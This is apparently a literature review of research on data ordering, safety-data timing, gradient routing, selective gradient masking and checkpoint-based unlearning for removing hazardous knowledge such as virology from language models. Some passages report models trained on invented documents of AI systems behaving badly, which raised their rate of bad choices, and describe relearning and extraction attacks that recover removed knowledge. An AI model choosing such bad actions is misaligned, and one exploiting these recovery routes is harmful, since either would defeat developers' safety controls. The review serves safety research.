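In those experiments, pretraining included at most one pass over the target data. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) repeated the target data many times in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, taking up to 5% of them from a 300-million-token dataset of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, pretraining made about 33 passes over the dataset. They then fine-tuned every model on the same dataset until its loss on unseen examples stopped falling.

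| Dataset | Reduction in final loss from mixing | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed to match the unmixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75-fold |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold |

On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. Mixing also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark and 4 on a music theory benchmark. The mixed models lost less of their general ability during fine-tuning, probably because they had less left to learn.

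These results show how well the models learned the data, since no training on unrelated data followed. The mixed models also trained on the specialised data many more times, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

With only 30 million tokens of music, the researchers got better results by adding it during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, at 1% of the mixture, than by mixing it in from the start. One of the runs that mixed it in from the start used 0.1%, which over 200 billion tokens comes to the same 200 million tokens of music, counting repeats. So for this dataset, adding the music late seems to have worked better than mixing in the same amount from the start.

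### When should safety data start?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested several points in pretraining at which to start adding data meant to make a model safer. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For some models, they also inserted a special marker into harmful text.

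The researchers added the safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, the models trained only on text that a filter had rated safe. All the models then went through the same instruction training, which included safety examples. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

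With ordinary text generation, the safest models after the mathematics stage were those that started getting safety data about 20% of the way through pretraining. With SafeBeam, which generates several continuations and drops those likely to lead to the harmful-text marker, starting the safety data at the beginning worked best. But when attackers optimized a string of text to break the model's refusals, SafeBeam worked better if the safety data started at 20% or 60%. Immediately after pretraining, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary generation.

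A later start also meant less safety data. Starting 20% of the way through pretraining left 480 billion tokens in which it could appear, while starting at 60% left 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this confound but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results. Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of safety data given only early would last.

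Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that late data can also have a lasting effect. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. For one model, invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure made up about 1% of the text in both stages. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with a good and a bad course of action.

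Before post-training, this model chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the baseline. On questions from sources that the invented documents didn't cover, the rates were 6% and 40%. Post-training narrowed the gap, with rates of 9% and 34% when the models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest. Adding the documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the run, gave most of the benefit, so the data apparently has to come before post-training but not necessarily early in pretraining.

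### Why passages seen only early still fade

Later exposure may explain why these results differ from those of Hubble, where passages inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining had faded by the end. Those passages did not appear again in training, whereas in the main experiments by Feng and colleagues, the music was part of the pretraining mixture and then made up the whole next stage.

Hubble's models also had much more later training, with 75 billion tokens after the first quarter, about 375 times the 200 million in the chemistry stage. Early mixing may protect the music through a short stage but not through a second pretraining run.

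The studies also measured different things. Hubble's strongest evidence concerns particular passages, whereas the music loss was measured on text the models hadn't been trained on. Training on a textbook can leave a model better at the subject even after it can no longer reproduce any of the book's sentences. Banaei and colleagues found that training OLMo 2 on many scientific papers improved its predictions of other papers, but they didn't measure how long this benefit lasted.

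Later text can also maintain a capability without repeating the documents that first taught it. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models on 12 kinds of text while mixing in a little of their pretraining data. They found that the rise in loss on general web text followed

$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{b}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{a}} + E$$

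where $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. For scientific papers, $B$ is 544 and $a$ is 0.74. Making 1% of the mixture pretraining data therefore multiplies $N$ by 6.4 in the formula, which cuts the part of the forgetting that depends on model size to about a quarter.

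This measures average loss on web text, so a model could still forget a rare fact if nothing related to it came up again. It is less likely to forget general biology, because later training stages often include scientific text. A model could plausibly forget the exact wording of a dangerous protocol but, by training on ordinary biology papers, retain most of the knowledge needed to understand or reconstruct it.

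### Is it the timing, the amount or the mixing?

The amount of music data can't be the whole explanation, because including it early, in pretraining, helped even when every model trained on it once. But that test didn't isolate the effect of timing, because the music in pretraining was also mixed with web text, while the music in the later stage came in one block with its own learning-rate schedule.

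The evidence suggests that mixing data in matters more than adding it early. Safety data did well with a delayed start, good-behaviour documents worked when added in midtraining, and the small music dataset did better when added late. We would not expect any of these results if the first part of pretraining were especially good at making knowledge permanent.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* also points toward mixing, though it tested how well models learn rather than how much they retain. Its models had 150 million parameters and trained on 4 billion tokens, with 4 million distinct tokens of target data. When the target data was instructions, adding web text to the final stage helped as much as having 2.06 times the target data. Also choosing the best split of the target data between the final stage and the earlier one raised this to 4.80 times. When the target data was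 code, adding web text helped as much as having 1.53 times the target data, and moving some of the code earlier gave no further gain.

When 75% of the code was already in the earlier stage, adding web text to the final stage no longer helped. The two methods may partly serve the same purpose, keeping the model from learning the target data in isolation. But they aren't fully interchangeable. Baek and colleagues added general text to fine-tuning at rates of 10% and 20%, and neither closed the gap with models that had seen the music in pretraining.

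Mixing data in early might make what it teaches harder to train away by connecting it to other knowledge. *Continual Memorization of Factoids* (2024) cites research suggesting that a model must be trained on a fact many times, in varied forms, to learn it properly in pretraining. When the new data is diluted with other data, the model can learn related things between repetitions. None of the early-mixing experiments measured these connections, so this remains a hypothesis.

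Developers can also make what a model learns harder to train away without changing the data order. Feng and colleagues reduced forgetting further with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* used an optimizer that favors parameter values where small changes do little harm. In an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, a short midtraining phase with this optimizer reduced forgetting from later mathematics training by 31%.

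More pretraining doesn't always protect what a model has learned from later training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that, after instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

To isolate the effect of timing, experimenters could mix the same music data into the first tenth of pretraining, the last tenth, or the whole run. They would use the same proportion of music in the two short windows, keep the learning rate constant, and add no music stage afterward. They would then train each model on chemistry for the same length of time.

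### What this could mean for hazardous knowledge

If early mixing makes a wanted skill durable, it may do the same for a hazardous one. This is an inference, because none of these experiments taught a model a hazardous skill during pretraining and then tried to remove it. An ordinary shuffled corpus spreads virology throughout pretraining, so this kind of early mixing is common. A developer who fine-tunes such a model on unrelated material shouldn't expect the virology to fade.

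Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested something similar with a harmless substitute. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". In one schedule, about 40% of the sentences broke the rules throughout pretraining. In the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, so the total number of rule-breaking sentences was about the same. They then trained both sets of models only on sentences that followed the rules.

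Afterwards, both sets almost always followed the rules when writing freely. But when a prompt triggered a particular rule, the models trained on the steady mixture gave more probability to answers that broke it. So the unwanted pattern survived better when it had been common from the start. The rising schedule also put more rule-following text early, however, so the cause could be either the late arrival of the unwanted pattern or the larger amount of early text showing the wanted one.

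Tice and colleagues found evidence that bad behaviour learned early does not always last. They trained one model on invented documents about AI systems behaving badly, which raised its rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% before post-training. After post-training, it made fewer bad choices than the baseline. They suggest that more exposure to the behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target. Their test measured the model's choices, so the result may not apply to its capabilities.

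The linear theory also suggests that early mixing could make hazardous knowledge less likely to be lost during unrelated training but easier to remove by unlearning. A separate virology feature would survive chemistry training because chemistry data never activates it. Unlearning would use virology text, which does activate the feature, and could weaken it without disturbing much else.

It is uncertain whether mixing creates separate features, and another experiment by Bruijns and colleagues suggests that it can do the opposite. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on earlier examples. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training. Others began with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even split.

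The researchers then replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average. In the models with the gradual schedule, accuracy on copy-first fell to 2%, while copy-last stayed at 99%. In the evenly mixed models that had learned both tasks, accuracy fell to 52% and 43%. When the researchers trained the models to refuse one of the tasks, the evenly mixed models often refused the other too, while the models with the gradual schedule rarely did.

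This is direct evidence that the training schedule can change where a network performs a task and how selectively later training can suppress it. But the networks were tiny, and copy-last made up about 70% of the examples in the gradual schedule and only half in the even schedule. Introducing copy-first early instead gave equivalent results.

Feng and colleagues compared pretraining that included a little specialised data with pretraining that included none, while Bruijns and colleagues compared learning two competing tasks together with learning them at different times. Virology in an ordinary corpus resembles both cases, because it is a small part of the mixture and the model learns it alongside the rest of biology.

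## Can training steer hazardous knowledge into parameters that can be deleted?

Ordinary training doesn't store virology separately from the rest of biology, and it is uncertain whether any data order would. Developers can instead choose where to store hazardous knowledge. They reserve some parameters before training starts, let hazardous text change only those, and set them to zero afterwards. *LACUNA* similarly confined knowledge to chosen parameters, but did so to test unlearning methods. Other researchers use this approach to remove knowledge, and apply it from the first step of pretraining.

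### Gradient routing

The general technique comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. It changes what a model learns from a text without changing what the model predicts while reading it. In one MLP layer, let $h$ be the list of hidden activations and $m$ a mask with one number per hidden unit. The mask depends on how the developer has labelled the text. The layer passes on

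$$h' = m \odot h + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{sg}(h)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The stop-gradient function, $\mathrm{sg}$, lets values through in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and blocks gradients in the backward pass, when the training software works out the update. The two terms always add up to $h$, so the prediction stays the same. In the backward pass, the mask multiplies each unit's gradient. An entry of 1 gives ordinary training. An entry of 0 stops the text from changing the weights that lead into the unit, and a negative entry moves those weights in the wrong direction.

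Suppose a layer has three hidden units and a developer reserves the third for virology. The mask for virology text is $(0, 0, 1)$ and the mask for everything else is $(1, 1, 1)$. All three units help predict every text, but virology text can train only the third, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters and 400,000 simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. They added 64 hidden units to each of the first five MLPs and trained the model from scratch. Training on words typical of the tree stories updated the new units normally and the original units in the opposite direction. They then deleted the new units and repaired the damage with brief training on 64 other stories.

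Routing removed more knowledge of tree stories than data filtering did when some of those stories were unlabelled and so treated as ordinary text in training. The advantage remained after the researchers retrained the models on 64 tree stories. But the routed model was also worse at other stories, and it got worse as they routed more text. When every tree story was labelled, data filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

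In a test closer to a real hazard, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so the immediate damage was general. After a short repair on web pages and 20 steps of retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.03 on web pages. This gap hardly changed when they left the 20 tokens out of the measurement. The removal was therefore somewhat selective, but retraining on two documents is a weak test of whether the knowledge can be recovered.

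### Selective Gradient Masking

In the original technique, the mask blocks updates to the weights leading into a hidden unit, but hazardous text can still change the weights leading out of it and every layer that has no mask. Blocking gradients partway through the network also distorts the updates to earlier layers. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which computes all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the update.

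Their largest model has 254 million parameters and 16 layers. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them. These reserved weights are the "forget parameters", and the model's dimensions imply that there are about 4.2 million of them, or 1.7% of the total. The rest are "retain parameters". They apply one of three rules to each piece of training text.

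| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Uses the whole network | Sets the retain parameters' gradients to zero | Forget parameters |
| Labelled retain | Sets the forget parameters to zero | Ordinary | Retain parameters |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | Ordinary | Both |

A classifier labels text only when its confidence is high, so most text can go unlabelled. After training, the developer permanently sets the forget parameters to zero.

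The rule for labelled retain text prepares the model for that deletion. Without it, deletion can also harm abilities the model should keep, as *Memorization Sinks* shows. In that experiment, repeated stories updated only some neurons, and all other stories updated only the rest. Deleting the neurons trained on repeated stories still made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew as training went on.

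The neurons reserved for repeated stories and the other neurons had adapted to each other. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 10 and the reserved neurons contribute 2. The other neurons then learn to contribute 8, so deleting the reserved ones leaves the output too low by 2. A proof for a simple linear network shows that this error has a minimum size, which at first grows with the number of updates since the reserved neurons last changed. So even when a text is assigned to fixed parameters, the training that follows it can affect how much deleting those parameters harms other outputs. SGTM counters this by training the model to work without its forget parameters.

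### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one attention head and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each of the model's 12 layers for Spanish. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate an imperfect classifier.

The researchers wanted the model to be bad at Spanish after the deletion, and at every error rate above zero it was worse than a model trained with data filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was almost as bad as a model that had never seen any Spanish. But it also learned English more slowly, and its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

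To measure how much Spanish had escaped into the retain parameters, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave a curve relating the amount of Spanish to the resulting Spanish loss. They then found the point on the curve that matched the SGTM model after deletion. When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. They call the ratio leakage:

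$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

So, in effect, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked through. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% for error rates up to 40%.

Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text. At a given labelling error rate, more text means more unlabelled Spanish, so the total amount that leaks falls only if the leakage ratio falls faster than the data grows. Spanish is also an easy case because much of its vocabulary is its own, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology.

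### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The model had 254 million parameters and was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology, which became the forget set. A random tenth of the other articles was labelled as retain data, and the rest had no label. The labels had natural errors, since articles on medicine or chemistry can also contain biology.

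Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter left out the biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, which they call the compute penalty.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
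|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

After deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation. It also retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. However, it showed a penalty of about 5% on general subjects (the paper also gives 6%), while the filtered models improved because they used the freed computation to train on more general text. A second experiment, which removed articles on the military and warfare, gave similar results.

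SGTM succeeded partly because the model learned little biology in the first place. Its biology penalty was already 85% before deletion, which is a problem for developers who want to give vetted biologists the full model and everyone else the reduced one. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 reserved hidden units per layer, in which biology text could also update the embeddings and the weights leading out of the MLPs. Its biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. So a model can learn the subject reasonably well and still lose most of it, but the removal is weaker than with either filter.

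### How quickly the biology comes back

In the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the finished model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

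The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and an attacker would need roughly two-thirds of that amount to undo SGTM. The filtered models show how long it takes to learn the subject from little or no prior training on it, a baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from most relearning tests. Against that baseline, SGTM did about as well as never training on the articles.

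The SGTM model may have taken longer than the weakly filtered model to relearn biology partly because it was slightly worse overall. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training had stopped early, at about the same general loss as the SGTM model. SGTM then took about as long as the weakly filtered model. It recovered some biology faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had hidden part of the knowledge rather than removing it.

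However, training can make a model slow to relearn knowledge even when that knowledge has no known location. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with gradient ascent on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model trained only on the filtered text to reach an unfiltered model's loss on those papers.

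The SGTM models are all tiny by current standards, too small to give meaningful answers on tests like WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured losses instead. Their forget set was also probably a larger share of the data than real hazardous text would be. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) has since tested gradient routing in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and again found that it removes knowledge much better than filtering does when labels are incomplete. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts, which are separate blocks of parameters that some large models divide their work among.

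### Absorption

The low leakage is surprising because unlabelled text can update every parameter. Cloud and colleagues explain it by an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved parameters. These features are also active on unlabelled text about the same subject and help to predict it, which reduces the error and therefore the gradient. The smaller gradient makes the rest of the network less likely to learn the same thing.

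Researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters so that, in the middle layers, the token "California" could train only one entry of the vector passed between layers. After training, the direction for that entry also lined up with the tokens "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", which the researchers had not restricted in this way.

Results from DEMix, a comparison method, show that the reserved parameters must also take part in predicting unlabelled text. DEMix gives each labelled domain its own MLPs and switches the others off. Unlabelled stories about trees therefore went through only the ordinary MLPs, which had to learn about trees. Deleting the tree MLPs removed the model's knowledge of trees only when every story about trees was labelled.

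Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of their Spanish model. They took a finished model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories with all the masking switched off, and measured the size of each gradient relative to the parameters it would change:

$$\frac{\|\nabla_\theta L\|}{\|\theta\|}$$

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the opposite. This supports absorption, because nothing was steering the gradients at that point.

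Gradient size alone doesn't explain why more Spanish didn't leak into the retain parameters, since Spanish and English stories produced gradients of nearly the same size there. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters. Measuring alignment, as Eichin and colleagues did in Pythia, could test this by showing whether updates to the retain parameters make Spanish easier to predict.

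### Does the labelled text have to come first?

If absorption depends on features the model has already learned from labelled text, unlabelled text that arrives before the model learns those features should leak more. Neither paper tests this. The experiments in their appendices vary which regions receive the routed text, which gradients the masks block and the classifier's errors, but not when the labelled text arrives. The gradient measurement comes from a finished model, so it can't show when the parameters began to specialize.

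As a simplified example, suppose the model predicts some feature of Spanish by adding a forget parameter $f$ and a retain parameter $r$, both starting at zero, and that the correct total is 1. Each update is proportional to the remaining error, $1 - f - r$. Labelled text changes only $f$, and unlabelled text changes both equally. Training continues until the error is zero, and then the developer deletes $f$. The value left in $r$ is the amount that leaked.

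If the labelled text comes first, $f$ reaches 1 and the error falls to zero, so the unlabelled text leaves $r$ unchanged. If the unlabelled text comes first, both parameters reach 0.5, which leaves no error for the labelled text to correct. If the two kinds are mixed and 80% of the text is labelled, $r$ grows a fifth as fast as $f$ and ends at 0.17.

Real networks have several layers, which changes the result for mixed text. As in the linear network that Feng and colleagues used to explain early mixing, let each contribution be the product of two equal weights, so that $f = s_f^2$ and $r = s_r^2$. With $e$ for the remaining error, the weights grow at the rates

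$$\frac{ds_f}{dt} = e\,s_f, \qquad \frac{ds_r}{dt} = 0.2\,e\,s_r$$

Growth is now proportional to the current size of the weight, so a small lead compounds.

| Order of the Spanish text | Left in $r$, one layer | Left in $r$, two layers starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled first | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Mixed, 80% labelled | 0.17 | 0.0006 |
| Unlabelled first | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On this account, mixing labelled text in from the start works almost as well as putting it first, which fits the low leakage in the Spanish model. The danger is labelling that starts late, for example because a developer builds a good virology classifier halfway through a training run. By then the retain parameters may already hold knowledge of virology, and routing the remaining virology text wouldn't move that knowledge out of them.

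The calculation leaves out all the other text, which keeps changing the retain parameters. Those changes might gradually erase the Spanish misplaced there, and later labelled stories would then rebuild the lost part in the forget parameters. Experimenters could test this by training three models on the same stories with the same labels, placing the labelled Spanish first, last or throughout, and comparing their leakage.

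### Neurons that rarely take part

The method in *Memorization Sinks* relies on this kind of erosion. It aims to let a model benefit from text that appears many times without keeping the exact wording. In each MLP, 70% of the hidden neurons are active for every text, and the other 30% form a pool of "sinks". Each text has its own fixed selection of sinks, 30% of the pool, which is active whenever the text appears. The method doesn't block any gradients. After training, the developer removes the whole pool.

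When the model reads a passage, both the shared neurons and the passage's sinks learn it. Every later text then trains the shared neurons again, which disturbs what they stored, but it trains only some of the passage's sinks. In a simplified model, the researchers prove that $n$ updates on other text lower the score of the passage's correct next token by at least

$$\gamma\, n\, \epsilon\, c$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is the smallest similarity between the activations for the passage and those for other texts, and $c$ is the lowest probability the model can give that token. Neurons that are active for fewer of the other texts lose less.

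Data order may therefore affect where the memory is stored. Suppose each reading of the passage adds 1 to the score in both the shared neurons and the sinks, and each update on other text subtracts 0.01 from the shared neurons' score and an average of 0.003 from the sinks'. If the passage appears every 40 updates, the shared neurons gain 0.61 per cycle and the sinks gain 0.88. If it appears every 100 updates, the shared neurons gain only 0.01 and the sinks gain 0.70. Spacing the repeats further apart therefore puts a larger share of the memory in the sinks.

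That is an inference from the theory, because the researchers never varied the spacing. They examined the process closely only once, using a single passage that appeared every 40 updates. An ordinary model repeatedly learned and forgot it, while the loss in the model with sinks stayed lower and steadier. Their theorem about the finished model also depends only on the total number of repeats and other updates, not on their order. But a model learns less from a passage it has just read, so the same number of repeats should have a different effect if they come close together.

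The main test used a 344-million-parameter model trained on 100 stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. Removing the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from near zero to about two-thirds of its value in a model that hadn't memorized them. The model was about as good at new stories as an ordinary one, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. Late in training, its loss on the repeated stories with the sinks removed began to rise, apparently because the shared neurons had memorized some of the text early on and then lost it.

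In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats switched on the wrong sinks, but much less well when 50% did. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could recover the text.

### A selection of neurons for every source

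Removing the whole pool erases everything the sinks hold. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, changed the method so that developers can remove one source at a time. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles for seven passes. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. Each article's title seeded a random-number generator, which picked the same 100 sinks for that article on every pass.

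The model has too few neurons to give each article its own, so each article uses a combination of 100 neurons, called sinks, and about 75,000 articles share each sink. Two articles have only 1.25 sinks in common on average, so each article's combination is almost entirely its own. To unlearn an article, the developer stops using its combination.

The researchers tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the results with a model retrained without the removed articles. They switched on the sinks of the most similar remaining article in place of each removed article's own. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept facts that other articles also contained. It also kept some article-specific facts, but the retrained model could answer those too, presumably by inferring the answers from its training data. When the researchers used NPO or gradient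 ascent on an ordinary model, it lost facts from similar articles about as fast as those from the target article.

They also removed a whole topic. They divided a collection of web text into 5,000 clusters by subject, treated the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster, and trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the model matched one never trained on the books, in its loss on their text and on questions about them. Prompts optimized to extract the text worked no better on it than on the model never trained on the books. After fine-tuning on part of the books, it recovered the rest no faster than that model learned it, whereas the same fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

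This separation did little harm to the model's general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

Switching sinks off is enough if the developer runs the model, but anyone who has the weights could switch them back on. Before releasing the weights, the developer would need to set those sinks to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues describe as an option. Removing one source this way should do little harm, but the damage adds up because each removal deletes 1.25% of the remaining sinks. Removing 55 randomly chosen articles would delete half the pool.

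For hazardous knowledge, the larger difficulty is that the method is designed to keep whatever several sources share. If ten papers describe the same dangerous technique, removing one paper leaves knowledge of the technique in the model. A developer would have to group all ten as one source before training, as the researchers did with the Harry Potter books. They call removal requests that don't match a predefined source an open problem.

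Order might also matter more here than the results suggest. According to Ghosal and colleagues, the separation arises because an article's sinks learn its facts first, and any traces in the shared neurons then fade. If the model trains on an article just before the run ends, those traces have little time to fade. The Wikipedia model last trained on each article somewhere in the final seventh of its run, so the researchers could check whether facts from the most recent articles survive removal more often.

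### The rule sets the location

In all these methods, a rule set before training determines where the knowledge goes, regardless of data order. An article labelled as biology updates the same 4.2 million parameters whether it comes in the first batch or the last, and a Wikipedia article's title always selects the same 100 sinks. Data order can still affect how much knowledge leaks into other parameters and how well the rest of the model works after the deletion.

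PackNet is an older method for teaching one network several tasks in turn. After each task, it finds parameters that the network can do without, sets them to zero and trains them on the next task. Where the network stores a skill therefore depends on when it learned it. Cloud and colleagues considered whether this could isolate a dangerous capability. They concluded that the developer would have to filter and order the training data so that the network didn't learn the capability earlier, in unknown parameters, and that filtering and ordering the data this way is impossible for many problems.

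## Can hazardous data be held back until last, so that it can be undone?

Cloud and colleagues doubted that developers could sort their data well enough to teach a model a dangerous skill last. Developers who can do this don't need to know where the model stores the skill. They train on everything they consider safe, save a checkpoint and only then add the hazardous documents. To remove what the model learned from those documents, they go back to the checkpoint.

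Going back to the earlier checkpoint also discards everything else the model has learned since, so if midtraining and post-training come after the hazardous data, the developer has to repeat both. The method also requires the developer to have kept that checkpoint. If only the finished model is available and the developer tries local unlearning instead, the late placement may make removal slower because of the recency effect.

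### Slices and shards

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) developed a general deletion method that relies on saved checkpoints, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. It divides the dataset into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by vote. Each shard is also divided into slices. A model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on, with a checkpoint saved before each new slice. To delete an example from slice 4, the developer reloads the checkpoint saved after slice 3 and repeats the remaining stages without that example.

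The cost depends on where the example falls in the order. With 50 slices and the same number of passes in each stage, deleting something from the last slice means repeating about 4% of the training, while deleting something from the first means repeating all of it. For an example at a random position among $R$ slices, the average share is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

so slicing saves at most a third of the work on average. It saves much more if the examples that people will want deleted are in the last slices.

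Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on small classifiers, using 20 shards and 50 slices. It handled eight deletion requests on shopping data 4.63 times faster than full retraining. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Sharding caused this loss because each model learned from only a twentieth of the data. Slicing didn't reduce accuracy as long as total training time stayed the same, so slices look much more useful than shards for a language model. Bourtoule and colleagues also point out that developers already save checkpoints regularly, so in most cases they would only have to change the order of the data.

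Grouping the data by how likely it is to be deleted can also reduce the number of shards that a deletion request affects. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, put examples they expected to be deleted together into the same shards of several small classifiers. A typical request then affected two to five of the ten shards, compared with eight or nine under random assignment. However, total unlearning time changed by less than 7% in either direction.

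In SISA, each stage repeats the earlier slices because a network trained only on new data forgets what it learned before. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, saw this forgetting when they trained image classifiers on one group of categories after another. Accuracy was 69.7% when each stage repeated 20% of the earlier data and 73.9% when it repeated 40%. Repeating clean data doesn't interfere with removal, since the checkpoint still predates the hazardous slice. A developer who adds virology last can therefore mix it with general text.

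### Tying each slice to its own layers

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, replaced most of the saved checkpoints with LoRA adapters that they could switch off. Their method, S3T, fine-tunes a pretrained model one layer at a time. It trains the adapter in the last layer on slice 1, freezes it, then trains the adapter in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and continues down through the network.

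A slice's place in the order therefore determines which layers it can affect. The first slice influences every adapter and the last only one. To delete something from slice 3 of 5, the developer switches off the adapters added for slices 3, 4 and 5 and keeps the other two. Data order here determines both where knowledge goes and how easily it can be removed, but only because the researchers tied each slice to a layer.

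If the deletion affects slice 1, every adapter must be discarded and only the pretrained model remains. To avoid this, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies, each on the slices in a different order. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has its adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If slice 2 is also affected, the third copy still has its adapters for slices 3 and 4.

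With 32 slices per shard and eight orders, the system handled about 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed complete retraining. Fine-tuning one layer at a time reduced performance only slightly. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned this way scored 51.6% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

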